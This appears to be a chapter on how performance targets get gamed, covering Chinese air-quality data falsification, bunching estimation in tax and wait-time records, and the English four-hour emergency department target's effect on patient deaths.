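The shape of the target affects only G, the gain from lying, while the choice of who keeps and checks the record affects p, the chance of being caught. If the person being measured keeps the record and nobody checks it, p is zero, and she gains by lying under any target that rewards a better figure.

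A hypothetical bus depot manager gets a bonus of 10,000 pounds in any month when at least 900 of the depot's 1,000 journeys run on time. She keeps the log herself. One month only 880 journeys are on time, so she would have to falsify 20 entries to get the bonus. If the council found out, she would lose her job, which would cost her 50,000 pounds in total. Only a passenger's complaint could expose her, and she puts the chance of that at 5 per cent. Falsifying the entries would cost her 2,500 pounds on average and earn her 10,000, so she does it.

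The council then starts picking 20 journeys a month at random and comparing the log with the times stored in the ticket machines. The chance that it picks at least one of her 20 false entries is about a third. Lying now costs her nearly 17,000 pounds on average, so she stops, although the bonus and the cutoff haven't changed. The council could also have the ticket machines send it the times directly, which would leave her no log to falsify.

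Neither remedy reduces effort diversion, just as an audit of the clinic's telephone log would not have stopped the queue-jumping on day 13. Suppose a journey counts as on time if the bus arrives within five minutes of the timetable. The manager will put a spare bus on a route where buses run six minutes late rather than one where they run 20 minutes late, because more journeys will then count as on time. To change her decision, the council would have to reward something else, such as a reduction in the total minutes of delay. That would change the target's shape, so the argument about control is much stronger for manipulation than for effort diversion.

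### Blue-sky days

Chinese air-quality reporting is close to a clean test, because automatic monitors replaced the local officials who had been reporting on their own cities. From 2000, major cities published a daily air pollution index from 0 to 500. A day at 100 or below was a "blue-sky day", and the central government used the number of these days to judge city officials.

*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) reports that air quality was worth 20 per cent of a city's environmental grade from 2006 to 2010. A city got no points if fewer than 30 per cent of its days were blue-sky days, all 20 points if more than 85 per cent were, and a proportionate number in between. Within that range, one more blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. There was also a national "model city" award. According to Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, a city could qualify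 for it from 2003 only if at least 80 per cent of its days were blue-sky days, and the government raised this cutoff to 85 per cent in 2007.

Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. A city can close factories to reduce pollution, but it cannot control the wind well enough to keep its readings just under the cutoff repeatedly. In 61 cities, 55 per cent of the sample, the number of days dropped abruptly just above the cutoff for PM10, the coarse particles responsible for most failed days. About 5 per cent of cities would show such a gap by chance. For sulphur dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day passed, 23 per cent of cities showed a gap.

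The rules made some of this easy. A city needed only 12 valid hours of PM10 readings to calculate a daily average, so it could discard the dirtiest hours and blame faulty equipment.

Ghanem and Zhang also compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar weather and visibility. If two such cities have the same air, their reported figures should have the same spread, but in nine pairs they did not. The discrepancies appeared mostly on clear days with little wind. Residents cannot see that a good figure is wrong on a clear day as they can on a hazy one, so p is lower and the model predicts more lying. The comparison depends on neighbouring cities having the same air, which Ghanem and Zhang call a strong assumption.

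Cities then switched to automatic monitors in three waves between 2012 and 2014, and the readings went straight to the central government. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after each city's switch. Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose too, which suggests residents had been underestimating the danger. Because cities switched on different days, no single national event can explain the jump, although new instruments may account for part of it.

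A rise of 35 per cent means that the earlier readings were about 26 per cent too low, far more than small adjustments near the cutoff could produce. If cities had taken a fifth off the readings on 15 per cent of days, and those days were twice as dirty as average, the overall average would have been only 6 per cent too low. Unless the new instruments explain most of the jump, cities must also have under-reported on many days when the cutoff made no difference. Ghanem and Zhang's test could not have detected this, because a city that takes the same amount off every reading leaves no gap at the cutoff. The size of the rise is strong evidence that control of the record mattered more than the cutoff.

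### Where the gaming went

Automatic monitors measure only the air that reaches them. In October 2016, police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air monitors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). That December, China's top court and prosecutor's office made such tampering a crime.

Caixin Global's *What Bad Air?* (2018) describes how the city of Shaoyang sent two trucks to spray water vapour near two monitoring stations during smog. The news site Sixth Tone cites engineers' estimates that these "mist cannons" can cut PM10 by 20 per cent and PM2.5, the finer particles, by 5 per cent. After a similar case in Shizuishan, the two heads of the sanitation station that ran the trucks received only public warnings. Such a light penalty would deter few officials, even if they were certain to be caught.

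Spraying a monitor is manipulation, because the rest of the city's air is as dirty as before. Cleaning up the neighbourhood around a monitor is effort diversion, which became widespread. In *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used satellite estimates to compare areas near monitors with areas farther away. The two had followed similar trends before automation. Afterwards, pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor was 3.2 per cent lower than in unmonitored areas, while the effect on cities as a whole was small and statistically insignificant. Signs of industrial activity near monitors became 10.1 per cent less likely. They also found 121 official documents from 72 cities that set out measures for the areas around monitors, such as traffic restrictions and dust control.

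The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities with a history of manipulating data, so some officials seem to have switched from manipulating data to cleaning the air mainly near monitors. But people near the monitors did get cleaner air, and the practice explains little of China's overall progress. *Selective siting or strategic cleaning?* (2020), a thesis on the same monitors, estimates that it could account for 5 per cent of the fall in PM2.5 between 2011 and 2017.

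Gaming continued after the central government changed the target's shape and began judging progress by the average reading across stations instead of relying only on a count of blue-sky days.

In 2016 the environment ministry transferred the upkeep of the stations from the cities to six private firms. It paid the firms itself and gave each of them stations in several provinces, so that they would not grow close to local officials. But cities could still hire the same firms for other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examines cities and firms that did business with each other at some point between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, the chance that a city gave a contract in any quarter to the firm running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3 to 5 per cent less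 pollution, while satellite readings of the same areas did not change. The increase in contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger and could still hope for promotion.

Fisman and colleagues calculate that in the more polluted cities these contracts undid 65 to 130 per cent of the improvement in air quality from the reform. The range is very rough, because it relies on another study's estimate of what an earlier monitoring programme achieved. Their figures for the readings are more reliable. They put the distortion at 3.3 to 5 per cent in some cities, much less than the 35 per cent jump that followed automation, so outside recording appears to have removed most of the manipulation but not all.

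### How much checking each target needs

The chance of detection depends on checks, which cost money, and Hood found that the officials in charge of Britain's targets spent little on them. *What's measured is what matters* (2006), a study of the English health service, criticises the assumption behind such regimes that "problems of measurement and gaming do not matter". An institution that will do only a few checks should consider how large a gain from lying those checks have to outweigh, because the size of that gain depends on the target's shape.

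Suppose the council replaces the depot manager's bonus with 100 pounds for every punctual journey above 800. She still earns 10,000 pounds if the depot has 900 punctual journeys, but a false entry is now worth 100 pounds and can no longer decide the whole bonus. The table shows how many random checks a month would make her lose, on average, by lying.

| Journeys short of 900 | Checks needed under the cutoff | Checks needed at 100 pounds a journey |
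|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 3 |
| 5 | 44 | 3 |
| 1 | 201 | 3 |

Under the cutoff, the manager who is only one journey short is the hardest to deter. A single false entry earns her the full 10,000 pounds, and 20 random checks would catch it in only 2 months out of 100. The straight line needs so few checks because each extra false entry earns her little and makes her easier to catch.

The cutoff does better at depots comfortably above it, where the council doesn't need to check, whereas the straight line still pays 100 pounds for every false entry. A cutoff also helps the council decide where to look. An honest depot will rarely finish with exactly 900 or 901 punctual journeys, so the council can save most of its checks for depots that report those totals. A manager who wants to avoid attention would have to claim 910 or 920, which requires more false entries and increases the chance that a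 check finds one. Ghanem and Zhang note that monitoring agencies could similarly use their methods to pick out cities for closer scrutiny.

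## How gaming at a cutoff is measured

When the council checks depots that report exactly 900 punctual journeys, it assumes that few honest depots would finish there. *Bunching estimation* is a way to quantify that assumption. *Bunching* means that more cases fall on the favoured side of a cutoff than would in a smooth distribution. Examples are the spike of patients leaving English emergency departments just before four hours and an unlikely number of bare passes in an exam. Economists developed the method to study taxes. *Bunching* (2016), a review by Henrik Kleven, lists later uses in education, regulation, social insurance and private pricing.

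### Counting the cases that moved

Suppose a year's records from the clinic with the 14-day target show about 100 patients at each length of wait up to 30 days, except near the cutoff.

| Recorded wait (days) | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients recorded | 130 | 180 | 290 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Patients expected | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
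| Difference | +30 | +80 | +190 | −90 | −80 | −60 | −40 | −30 |

A researcher first sorts the cases into bins of equal width, here one day each. She then leaves out the bins near the cutoff, because the target may have changed their counts, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The part of the curve that crosses the gap is the *counterfactual*, her estimate of what the recorded counts would have been without a cutoff. Here it is a flat line at 100.

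Finally, she compares the recorded counts with the expected ones. Days 12 to 14 have 300 more patients than expected (600 instead of 300), and days 15 to 19 have 300 fewer (200 instead of 500). The natural reading is that 300 patients who would have waited 15 to 19 days were recorded at 12 to 14. If so, half the patients recorded just inside the target are there because of the target.

Real data are rarely flat, so the curve is usually a polynomial in the bin's position *z*:

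count in a bin = β₀ + β₁z + β₂z² + … + βₚzᵖ + a separate term for each left-out bin + error

The separate terms absorb whatever the left-out bins contain, so those bins don't affect the fitted curve. The researcher then drops these terms and calculates values from the polynomial alone.

The researcher also has to decide how many bins to leave out. The pile-up is usually sharp enough for her to choose the near edge of the window by eye, but the dip on the other side fades gradually. Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, sets the far edge by widening the window until the missing cases equal the excess, since every extra case on the favoured side must have come from the other. At the clinic, a window ending at day 15 accounts for 90 missing patients. The total rises to 170 at day 16, 230 at day 17, 270 at day 18 and 300 at day 19, where it equals the excess and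 she stops. With real data, she would refit the curve each time she widened the window.

The World Bank's beginner's guide, *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, lists two assumptions behind this method. One is that cases move in only one direction and stay within the window. The clinic could easily break this assumption by giving a day-20 patient's slot to someone on day 13. If the day-20 patient then waits 25 days, the swap has changed a bin that the researcher used to draw her curve.

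The other assumption is that the distribution would have been smooth without the cutoff. If the clinic's doctors often ask patients to come back in a fortnight, many waits will be 14 days long whatever the target is. Waseem had a similar problem with self-employed Pakistanis, about 60 per cent of whom declared their income in whole thousands of rupees. The tax brackets also began at round numbers, so rounding caused some of the pile-up there. He measured the pile-up at round numbers that were not cutoffs and subtracted it from the pile-up at the brackets. He also studied the people who did not round. The clinic's researcher could likewise look for a pile-up at 7, 21 and 28 days.

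### From a pile-up to an elasticity

Tax economists want to know how strongly people respond as well as how many do. They use the *elasticity of taxable income*, the percentage by which declared income rises when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra pound. Emmanuel Saez, an economist at Berkeley, showed in 2010 how to estimate it from the pile-up at a kink. For a small response, his formula is approximately

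e ≈ b / (z* × ln((1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁)))

where z* is the income at the kink, and t₀ and t₁ are the tax rates below and above it. The excess divided by the counterfactual density gives b, which is an amount of money.

Suppose the tax rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent at 50,000 pounds. A researcher using bins 500 pounds wide expects 100 people in each and finds 300 more people than expected around the kink. Those 300 people would normally fill three bins, so b is 1,500 pounds. The logarithm of 0.8/0.6 is 0.288, and the elasticity is 1,500/(50,000 × 0.288), or about 0.10. This means that if the government let people keep 10 per cent more of each extra pound, they would declare about 1 per cent more income.

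The reasoning behind b is that the 300 people would otherwise have earned between 50,000 and 51,500 pounds, with 100 in each 500-pound band. The one who would have earned the most gave up 1,500 pounds to stay at the kink. People further up also earn a little less than they would have, so there is no gap above the kink like the clinic's.

The weak point is the figure of 100 people per bin, because nobody can observe how many people would have earned between 50,000 and 51,500 pounds without the kink. If the true number was 300 per bin, the same pile-up means people gave up only 500 pounds, and the elasticity is 0.03. If it was 50 per bin, they gave up 3,000 pounds, and the elasticity is 0.21.

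In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) prove that any positive elasticity fits the incomes observed under a single tax schedule with a kink, unless the researcher restricts what people would have chosen to earn without the kink. They construct three populations with elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 that produce exactly the same distribution of income. Making the kink smaller does not solve this. Fitting a polynomial gives an estimate only because the researcher has assumed the shape of the unobserved part of the distribution. When Blomquist and colleagues instead set upper and lower limits on that part, using data like Saez's, the range of possible elasticities was wide.

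They accept that a pile-up at a kink shows that people respond to the tax, but they object to inferring the size of the response from the size of the pile-up. The same objection applies to the pile-up at a notch, but a notch also leaves a hole in the distribution, which gives researchers more evidence. Researchers can learn even more by comparing similar people who face different tax schedules.

### Taxpayers who did not move

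At a notch, some choices leave a person worse off by any standard, so researchers can see who has failed to respond. Slemrod gives an American example in *Buenas notches* (2013). A married couple with an income of 30,000 dollars could claim a tax credit worth half of the first 2,000 dollars they saved for retirement. At 30,001 dollars they could claim only a fifth of those savings, so one more dollar of income could cost them 600 dollars.

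Pakistan's income tax had many such jumps, because a person paid a single rate on her whole income and the rate rose at each bracket. At 500,000 rupees, earning one more rupee raised a self-employed person's tax by 12,500 rupees and a wage earner's by 5,000. If the rate rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent, someone who earns 500,000 keeps 450,000, while someone who earns 510,000 keeps only 446,250 and would have to earn about 514,300 to keep as much. Economists call the range between 500,000 and about 514,300 the *dominated region*, because anyone in it could have more money for less work by earning exactly 500,000.

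Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied Pakistan's tax returns, and Waseem's book extends this work to about four million returns from 2006 to 2009. Incomes clustered below every notch they examined. At four of the notches for the self-employed, the excess number of people was between 1.7 and 5.5 times the number expected in a 500-rupee bin.

The dominated regions at those four notches, which should have been empty, held between 51 and 86 per cent of the self-employed people the counterfactual predicted there. For wage earners the share was as high as 90 per cent. The self-employed people in these regions were losing at least 2.5 per cent of their income by staying where they were.

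If 80 per cent of people cannot or do not respond, the pile-up is a fifth of the size it would be if everyone did. Kleven and Waseem correct for this by dividing the pile-up by the share who do respond. The corrected figure is two to seven times the observed one for the self-employed and about ten times for wage earners. They assume that people a little further above the notch are as unlikely to respond as those in the dominated region. People further up are probably even less likely to respond, since they have less to gain by moving, and the correction would then be too small.

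Wage earners often have fixed hours and salaries, which explains part of the difference. Some people also misunderstood the tax. Between 15 and 30 per cent of the self-employed in the dominated regions calculated a tax bill that did not match their declared income, compared with 5 to 10 per cent of those in the pile-up. Almost everyone left the dominated regions within three years. Others took their place, but the total number there slowly fell as the pile-ups grew. A small pile-up in the first year of a target is therefore weak evidence that people will not learn to game it.

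In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule and a new one with kinks. For anyone who chose the schedule with the lower tax, this in effect replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. The pile-ups at the old notches disappeared, and the small ones at some of the new kinks were not statistically significant. This supports the view that people's responses concentrate where the reward jumps. However, the stakes differed, because a small change in income can gain a person a lot at a notch but not at a kink.

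### Blurred pile-ups and lasting effects

People often miss the cutoff they are aiming for. A plumber who wants to earn exactly 50,000 pounds may have to choose between finishing the year at 49,200 and taking a job that brings her to 51,000. Pile-ups at kinks therefore tend to spread out, and some of the excess can fall outside the window.

At the clinic, a receptionist who cannot control waits precisely might put some of the moved patients on days 10 and 11. The researcher treats those days as unaffected, so the extra patients pull her curve upwards. If it rises to 110 patients a day, the excess on days 12 to 14 falls from 300 to 270, and she also misses the moved patients on days 10 and 11.

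Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, tested the usual method on simulated taxpayers who, like the plumber, choose from a scattering of possible incomes. In some versions it underestimated the true elasticity by as much as half. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals, which should miss the true value one time in 20, missed it in more than 90 per cent of simulations. Anagol and colleagues replace the hand-picked window with the average distance between the incomes open to a person, which they estimate from the spread of the pile-up. For South African small businesses, this gave elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 at the middle and upper kinks, about twice the usual method's estimates. Because the simulations share the new method's assumptions, they are better evidence of how badly the old method can fail than that the new one is right.

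South African firms and individuals clustered below the income at which tax first becomes due and were sparser just above it. They behaved as if they faced a notch, although the law created only a kink. Anagol and colleagues suggest that paying any tax at all may be a nuisance, or that people wrongly think the higher rate applies to their whole income. If so, how people respond to a target depends on the shape they believe it has.

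Gaming is also harder to measure when a cutoff stays in place for years, because the cutoff can affect the later incomes of people who are no longer near it. If a worker turns down a pay rise to keep a benefit, for example, her next rise starts from a lower salary. Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, shows that this can bias the usual estimates, and proposes following the same people or organisations from year to year. A researcher can then compare how often organisations grow just enough to reach the cutoff with how often organisations of other starting sizes grow by the same amount.

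Marx applied this to American charities, which can file a simpler tax form if their income is below a threshold. He found that the threshold permanently slowed the growth of some charities. Others near it disappeared from the data, most likely because they filed late or not at all. These disappearances were at least as important as the pile-up. The clinic's equivalent would be a patient the receptionist never records, who adds to the missing cases but not to the excess.

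Like the test of Chinese pollution readings, these methods all miss a distortion that shifts every figure equally. They also cannot measure gaming under an open-ended target, because there is no cutoff where cases can pile up. The number of studies that find bunching is therefore weak evidence of whether cutoffs produce more gaming than open-ended targets. To compare the two, researchers need a second record, such as the automatic monitor readings that exposed years of false air-quality figures in China.

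### Company profits just above zero

Zero profit is a cutoff for companies even when no contract mentions it, because investors and lenders may see a small profit very differently from a small loss. David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev reported in 1997 that American companies had fewer small losses and more small profits than a smooth distribution of earnings would contain. They concluded that many companies were adjusting their earnings to stay above zero.

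Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton disputed this reading in 2005, arguing that the way researchers select and scale the data could produce the same pattern. To compare large companies with small ones, researchers commonly divide profits by the company's market value. Suppose one company loses a cent per share and its shares cost 50 cents, while another earns a cent per share and its shares cost 20 dollars. After the division, the loss is 2 per cent and the profit is 0.05 per cent, so the loss is now much further from zero than the profit. If companies with small losses generally have cheaper shares, the division can create a dip just below zero without anyone adjusting the accounts.

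The dispute is again about the counterfactual, since nobody knows how profits near zero would be distributed if every company reported honestly. The distribution can also be irregular there for innocent reasons. Waseem found a modest cluster around zero in Pakistani company tax returns and attributes it to the many firms that earn very little. Some companies surely turn a small loss into a small profit, but we can't tell how many from the dip alone.

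### Telling real change from manipulation

Even a perfect estimate of 300 moved patients would not show whether the clinic had improved its service, diverted effort or altered its records.

One solution is to compare the figure with a record that someone else keeps. Pakistani wage earners declare their own taxable income, but their employers separately report what they paid them. A worker who only invents a deduction moves the declared income below the cutoff but doesn't change the employer's figure. Kleven and Waseem compared the pile-ups in the two sets of figures and concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. The method assumes that employers report wages honestly, which earlier research on tax enforcement suggests they mostly do.

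Where there is no second record, researchers can ask whether a real change would have been worth making. Pakistani companies owed either a tax on profits or a small tax on sales, whichever was larger. For most companies in 2006, 2007 and 2009, the profit tax was 35 per cent and the sales tax 0.5 per cent, so the two were equal when profits were 1.43 per cent of sales. A company with true profits of 5 per cent of sales could reduce its tax by inventing costs, but only until its declared profits fell to 1.43 per cent, because below that point it owed the sales tax, which did not depend on costs.

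Companies piled up at 1.43 per cent. For newer small companies, which paid a lower rate on profits, the pile-up was at 2.5 per cent, and after the sales tax doubled in 2010 it appeared at 2.86 per cent. There was no pile-up in 2008, when there was no sales tax of this kind. Because the pile-up moved with the tax rates each time, the taxes almost certainly caused it.

Companies could in principle have reached that point by changing what they produced. Waseem shows that the change in a company's declared profit rate is roughly

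(sales tax rate² / profit tax rate) × elasticity of output + fall in invented costs as a share of sales

The bracket equals 0.005²/0.35, or about 0.00007. The pile-up for companies on the 35 per cent rate implies a change of about 0.95 percentage points, or 0.0095. If no company had changed its invented costs, the elasticity of output would have to be about 133, meaning that a sales tax of 0.5 per cent would have made companies cut production by half or more. That is not credible, so nearly all of the change must have come from the costs they declared.

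Without the sales tax, the companies in this pile-up would have invented more costs and declared even lower profits. They stopped at the point where another invented cost no longer saved them any tax, as we would expect if a limit on the reward also limits gaming. A researcher who took every pile-up as a count of cheats would have mistaken this reduction in cheating for an increase.

Neither approach identifies effort diversion, because effort diversion produces a real change. Slemrod describes how Indonesia's lower tax on motorcycles led to a new kind of motorcycle with three wheels and long benches for up to eight passengers. An inspector would find that the maker had built what it declared. To detect effort diversion, a researcher needs evidence about the goal itself. At the clinic, the researcher would have to find out whether the patients seen on day 13 were less ill than those left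 waiting until day 25.

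## Hospital waiting times: can a gamed target still do good?

A waiting-time target can lead to a lot of gaming and still leave patients better off. Judging whether patients are better off requires evidence about their health, which researchers can get for England's emergency departments by linking each visit to the national death records.

### A cutoff for each patient and another for each hospital

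From December 2004, English hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the required share to 95 per cent in November 2010. The target therefore has two cutoffs, four hours for each patient and 95 per cent for each hospital.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that in 2011/12 a hospital that fell below the second cutoff, 95 per cent, in any week owed about 300 dollars for every patient who had overstayed. It earned about 140 dollars from an average patient. A hospital with 1,000 patients in a week thus owed nothing if 50 overstayed and about 15,300 dollars if 51 did. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. Departments brought in computer systems that flagged patients nearing the time limit, and most hired staff to track waiting times.

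Managers, doctors and regulators told Gruber and colleagues that the exact percentage mattered less than you would expect from the fines. Hospitals tried every day to get as many patients as possible out within four hours, so in practice they treated the target as close to a maximising one, although four hours was still a cutoff for each patient.

### Ambulances at eight minutes

*What's measured is what matters*, by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, covers the target's early years, when the government published star ratings for health service organisations and managers with poor results risked dismissal. The reported share of emergency patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004, although more people were using the departments.

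Hospitals reported dealing with 96 per cent of patients within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey reported being dealt with that quickly. Some patients will have misjudged the time or counted from a different moment, but 19 points is a large gap.

Some of the tactics Bevan and Hood list were manipulation. Hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which also kept the ambulances from other calls. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency, and some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Other tactics were effort diversion. Hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring their performance.

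Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. This target dated from 1996, but some services managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000. In 2002–03 it became a key part of their star ratings, and by the end of that year the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent. Inspectors then found that a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls declines gradually with each extra minute of response time, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes. Services also had some freedom to decide which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10 to over 50 per cent. There were strong allegations that some had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where an ambulance can reach more people in eight minutes.

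The worst harm Bevan and Hood describe happened at a major hospital that kept accurate records but diverted effort from care that no target covered. It met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. According to the hospital's own incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Officials did so little checking that Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real, but a comparison within the United Kingdom suggests that much of it was. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10 per cent of those on lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Misreporting could explain that difference only if it was very common in England, and spot checks at 41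 English hospital trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals) found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. England may still have been improving for reasons other than star ratings.

### What happened to the patients whom hospitals hurried

Gruber and colleagues studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving spikes sharply just before four hours, a pattern absent from the records of a large Californian hospital. They used the bunching method to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target. The target affected patients who left between three hours and six hours 40 minutes after arriving, shortening their stays by 21 minutes on average. Patients who would have stayed past four hours but left before then because of the target left 59 minutes sooner. Across all patients, stays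 were 7 minutes shorter on average, which implies that the target moved about one patient in eight to before the four-hour mark.

False entries could produce the same spike. In honest records, a stay in minutes is as likely to end in a 3 as in a 7, whereas people who alter times tend to favour certain digits. A test of last digits suggested that less than 1 per cent of records were wrong, although it could miss a clerk who varied the last digit. Also, 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, and they would hardly have accepted the fines and bad publicity if they could have safely altered a few more records.

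Doctors admitted many more patients to a ward just before four hours than a little earlier, but this could happen even if they made the same decisions about each patient as they would without the target. Patients with complicated illnesses stay longer and are more likely to need a ward, so hurrying them out before four hours raises the admission rate in the last hour. Gruber and colleagues call this the *composition effect*, and they call a change in what happens to the same patients the *distortion effect*.

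To separate the two, suppose that 100 patients leave between three and four hours. Sixty would have left then anyway, and 40 would have stayed longer without the target. If doctors normally admit 30 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second, the composition effect alone gives

expected admission rate = 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%

Admissions beyond the rate expected without the target are a distortion. That rate was 37.9 per cent and the actual rate was 42.5 per cent, so the target led doctors to admit nearly five extra patients in every hundred. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in days spent in hospital or in procedures, and Gruber and colleagues conclude that many were placeholders, made to get patients out of the emergency department before the deadline. These admissions were gaming, and they raised what the government paid hospitals by about 5 per cent,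 or 129 dollars per patient.

The same method implies that 2.9 per cent of these patients would have died within 30 days without the target. The actual rate was 0.4 percentage points lower, a fall of 14 per cent. Gruber and colleagues estimate that this saved 17,800 lives in 2012/13. The journal version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), reports the same 14 per cent. After a year the reduction had shrunk to 0.3 points, or 3 per cent, and this estimate is only weakly significant. If each survivor gained one year, the target cost about 43,000 dollars per year of life, slightly above the range that the British health service normally regards as good value.

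Shorter waits and extra admissions could both have saved lives, but two comparisons by Gruber and colleagues point to the shorter waits. Waits fell more for patients with more dangerous diagnoses, while their admissions rose no more than other patients' did, and their death rates fell the most. On days when the wards were crowded, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, but waits fell by about as much as usual and the effect on deaths was much the same. Deaths from strokes and lung disease, where quick treatment matters, fell substantially, while deaths from cancer did not change significantly.

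### Did hospitals choose whom to hurry?

The estimate depends on what would have happened to the 40 moved patients in the example without the target. Nobody can observe this, so Gruber and colleagues infer it from patients who did stay past four hours. If doctors hurried out the patients who were easiest to move and kept the most unstable ones, those left behind would be unusually sick. The expected death rate for the moved patients would then be too high, and so would the estimate of lives saved.

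Gruber and colleagues tested this by applying their method to patient characteristics that no target can change, such as age. Any gap between the expected and actual figures must then come from how patients were selected.

| Characteristic | Gap between actual and expected |
|---|---|
| Age | None detectable |
| Arrival by ambulance | None detectable |
| Sex | Share of men 0.5 points lower |
| Score for past illness | 4 per cent higher |
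| Risk of death predicted from all four | None detectable |

The assumption fails slightly for sex and past illness. The gap in past illness suggests that doctors slightly favoured patients with worse medical histories, which would make the target's effect on deaths look smaller than it was. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose between patients, since a typical department had only three or four approaching the limit at any time, and about as many doctors on duty.

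The test is less able to detect differences in how ill patients were that day. Two 70-year-olds with the same medical history may both arrive by ambulance, but only one with a stable heart rhythm. Separate estimates for each diagnosis gave similar overall results, which is some reassurance, but a diagnosis covers both mild and severe cases. In the example, selection could explain the entire fall of 0.4 points only if the 40 moved patients were one percentage point less likely to die than the method assumes. That is possible but would be surprising, because the measured differences are so small. Some benefit seems likely, but the exact figure of 14 per cent is less certain.

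Hospitals diverted effort between patients. When many people were close to the four-hour target, newly arrived patients likely to stay between three and four hours waited longer. Gruber and colleagues found no such delay for patients likely to leave sooner.

They compare a cutoff with no incentive, with the same staff and computers. The comparison shows that hurrying doctors was better than leaving them alone, because doctors had been letting patients wait too long. A different form of incentive might have hurried them just as well with fewer placeholder admissions.

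### The patient who has already waited five hours

Once a patient has waited more than four hours, the target gives the hospital no further reason to hurry, just as the clinic gained nothing by seeing its day-20 patient. A doctor with a few free minutes can improve the figures by seeing someone who has waited three hours 50 minutes, but not by getting a patient who has waited nine hours to a ward sooner.

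Hospitals last met the 95 per cent target in 2013–14, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). The share of patients dealt with within four hours fell to 70.8 per cent in 2022–23, then rose gradually to 74.9 per cent in 2025–26. The share of patients who spent 12 hours or more in the larger and specialist departments has grown from about 3 per cent before the pandemic to about 10 per cent. The Office for National Statistics found that people who waited that long were twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who waited two hours. Some of that difference probably reflects how ill they were to begin with.

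The improvement in hospitals' four-hour figures is measured from the low point of 2022–23, and the tripling from before the pandemic. Because the two trends start at different dates, they do not show that hospitals improved their figures by neglecting the people who had already missed the deadline.

Crowding is the main rival explanation. Patients whom doctors have decided to admit cannot leave the emergency department until a bed is free. Between 2011–12 and 2025–26, the number of people needing admission from emergency departments rose from 3.7 million to 4.8 million a year, and average bed occupancy rose from 87 to 92 per cent. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine considers 85 per cent occupancy compatible with safe care and the four-hour target. In April 2026, patients who were well enough to go home took up 14.7 per cent of bed days. Hospitals employed 34 per cent more doctors in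 March 2025 than four years earlier, but waiting times did not improve to a similar degree, which suggests staffing was not the main constraint.

Crowding explains the rise in very long waits better than the four-hour target does, because the target was already in force when only 3 per cent of patients waited 12 hours. The two may still reinforce each other, because a shortage of beds pushes many more patients past four hours, after which further waiting does not affect the target. If neglect after four hours were important, long waits should also have risen among patients who went home without needing a bed. Comparing them with admitted patients in the same hospitals would help to separate the two explanations.

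The national figure also combines very different departments. Minor injury units and specialist departments deal with about 96 per cent of patients on time, compared with 60.9 per cent at the major departments. A hospital that treats 100 more sprained ankles in a minor injury unit can therefore raise its overall share of patients dealt with on time without shortening the wait for anyone seriously ill.

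### Eighteen weeks for planned care

Planned treatment, such as a hip replacement, has had a similar target since 2012. At the end of each month, at least 92 per cent of the patients on a hospital's waiting list should have been there for less than 18 weeks:

share = patients waiting less than 18 weeks / all patients waiting

A hospital cannot undo a breach of the four-hour rule, but a patient who has waited more than 18 weeks counts against it every month until it treats her or takes her off the list. It therefore gains as much by treating someone who has waited 50 weeks as by treating someone who is about to reach 18. But the target gives it no reason to prefer the 50-week patient, and it gains less by treating an urgent patient who joined the list a month ago.

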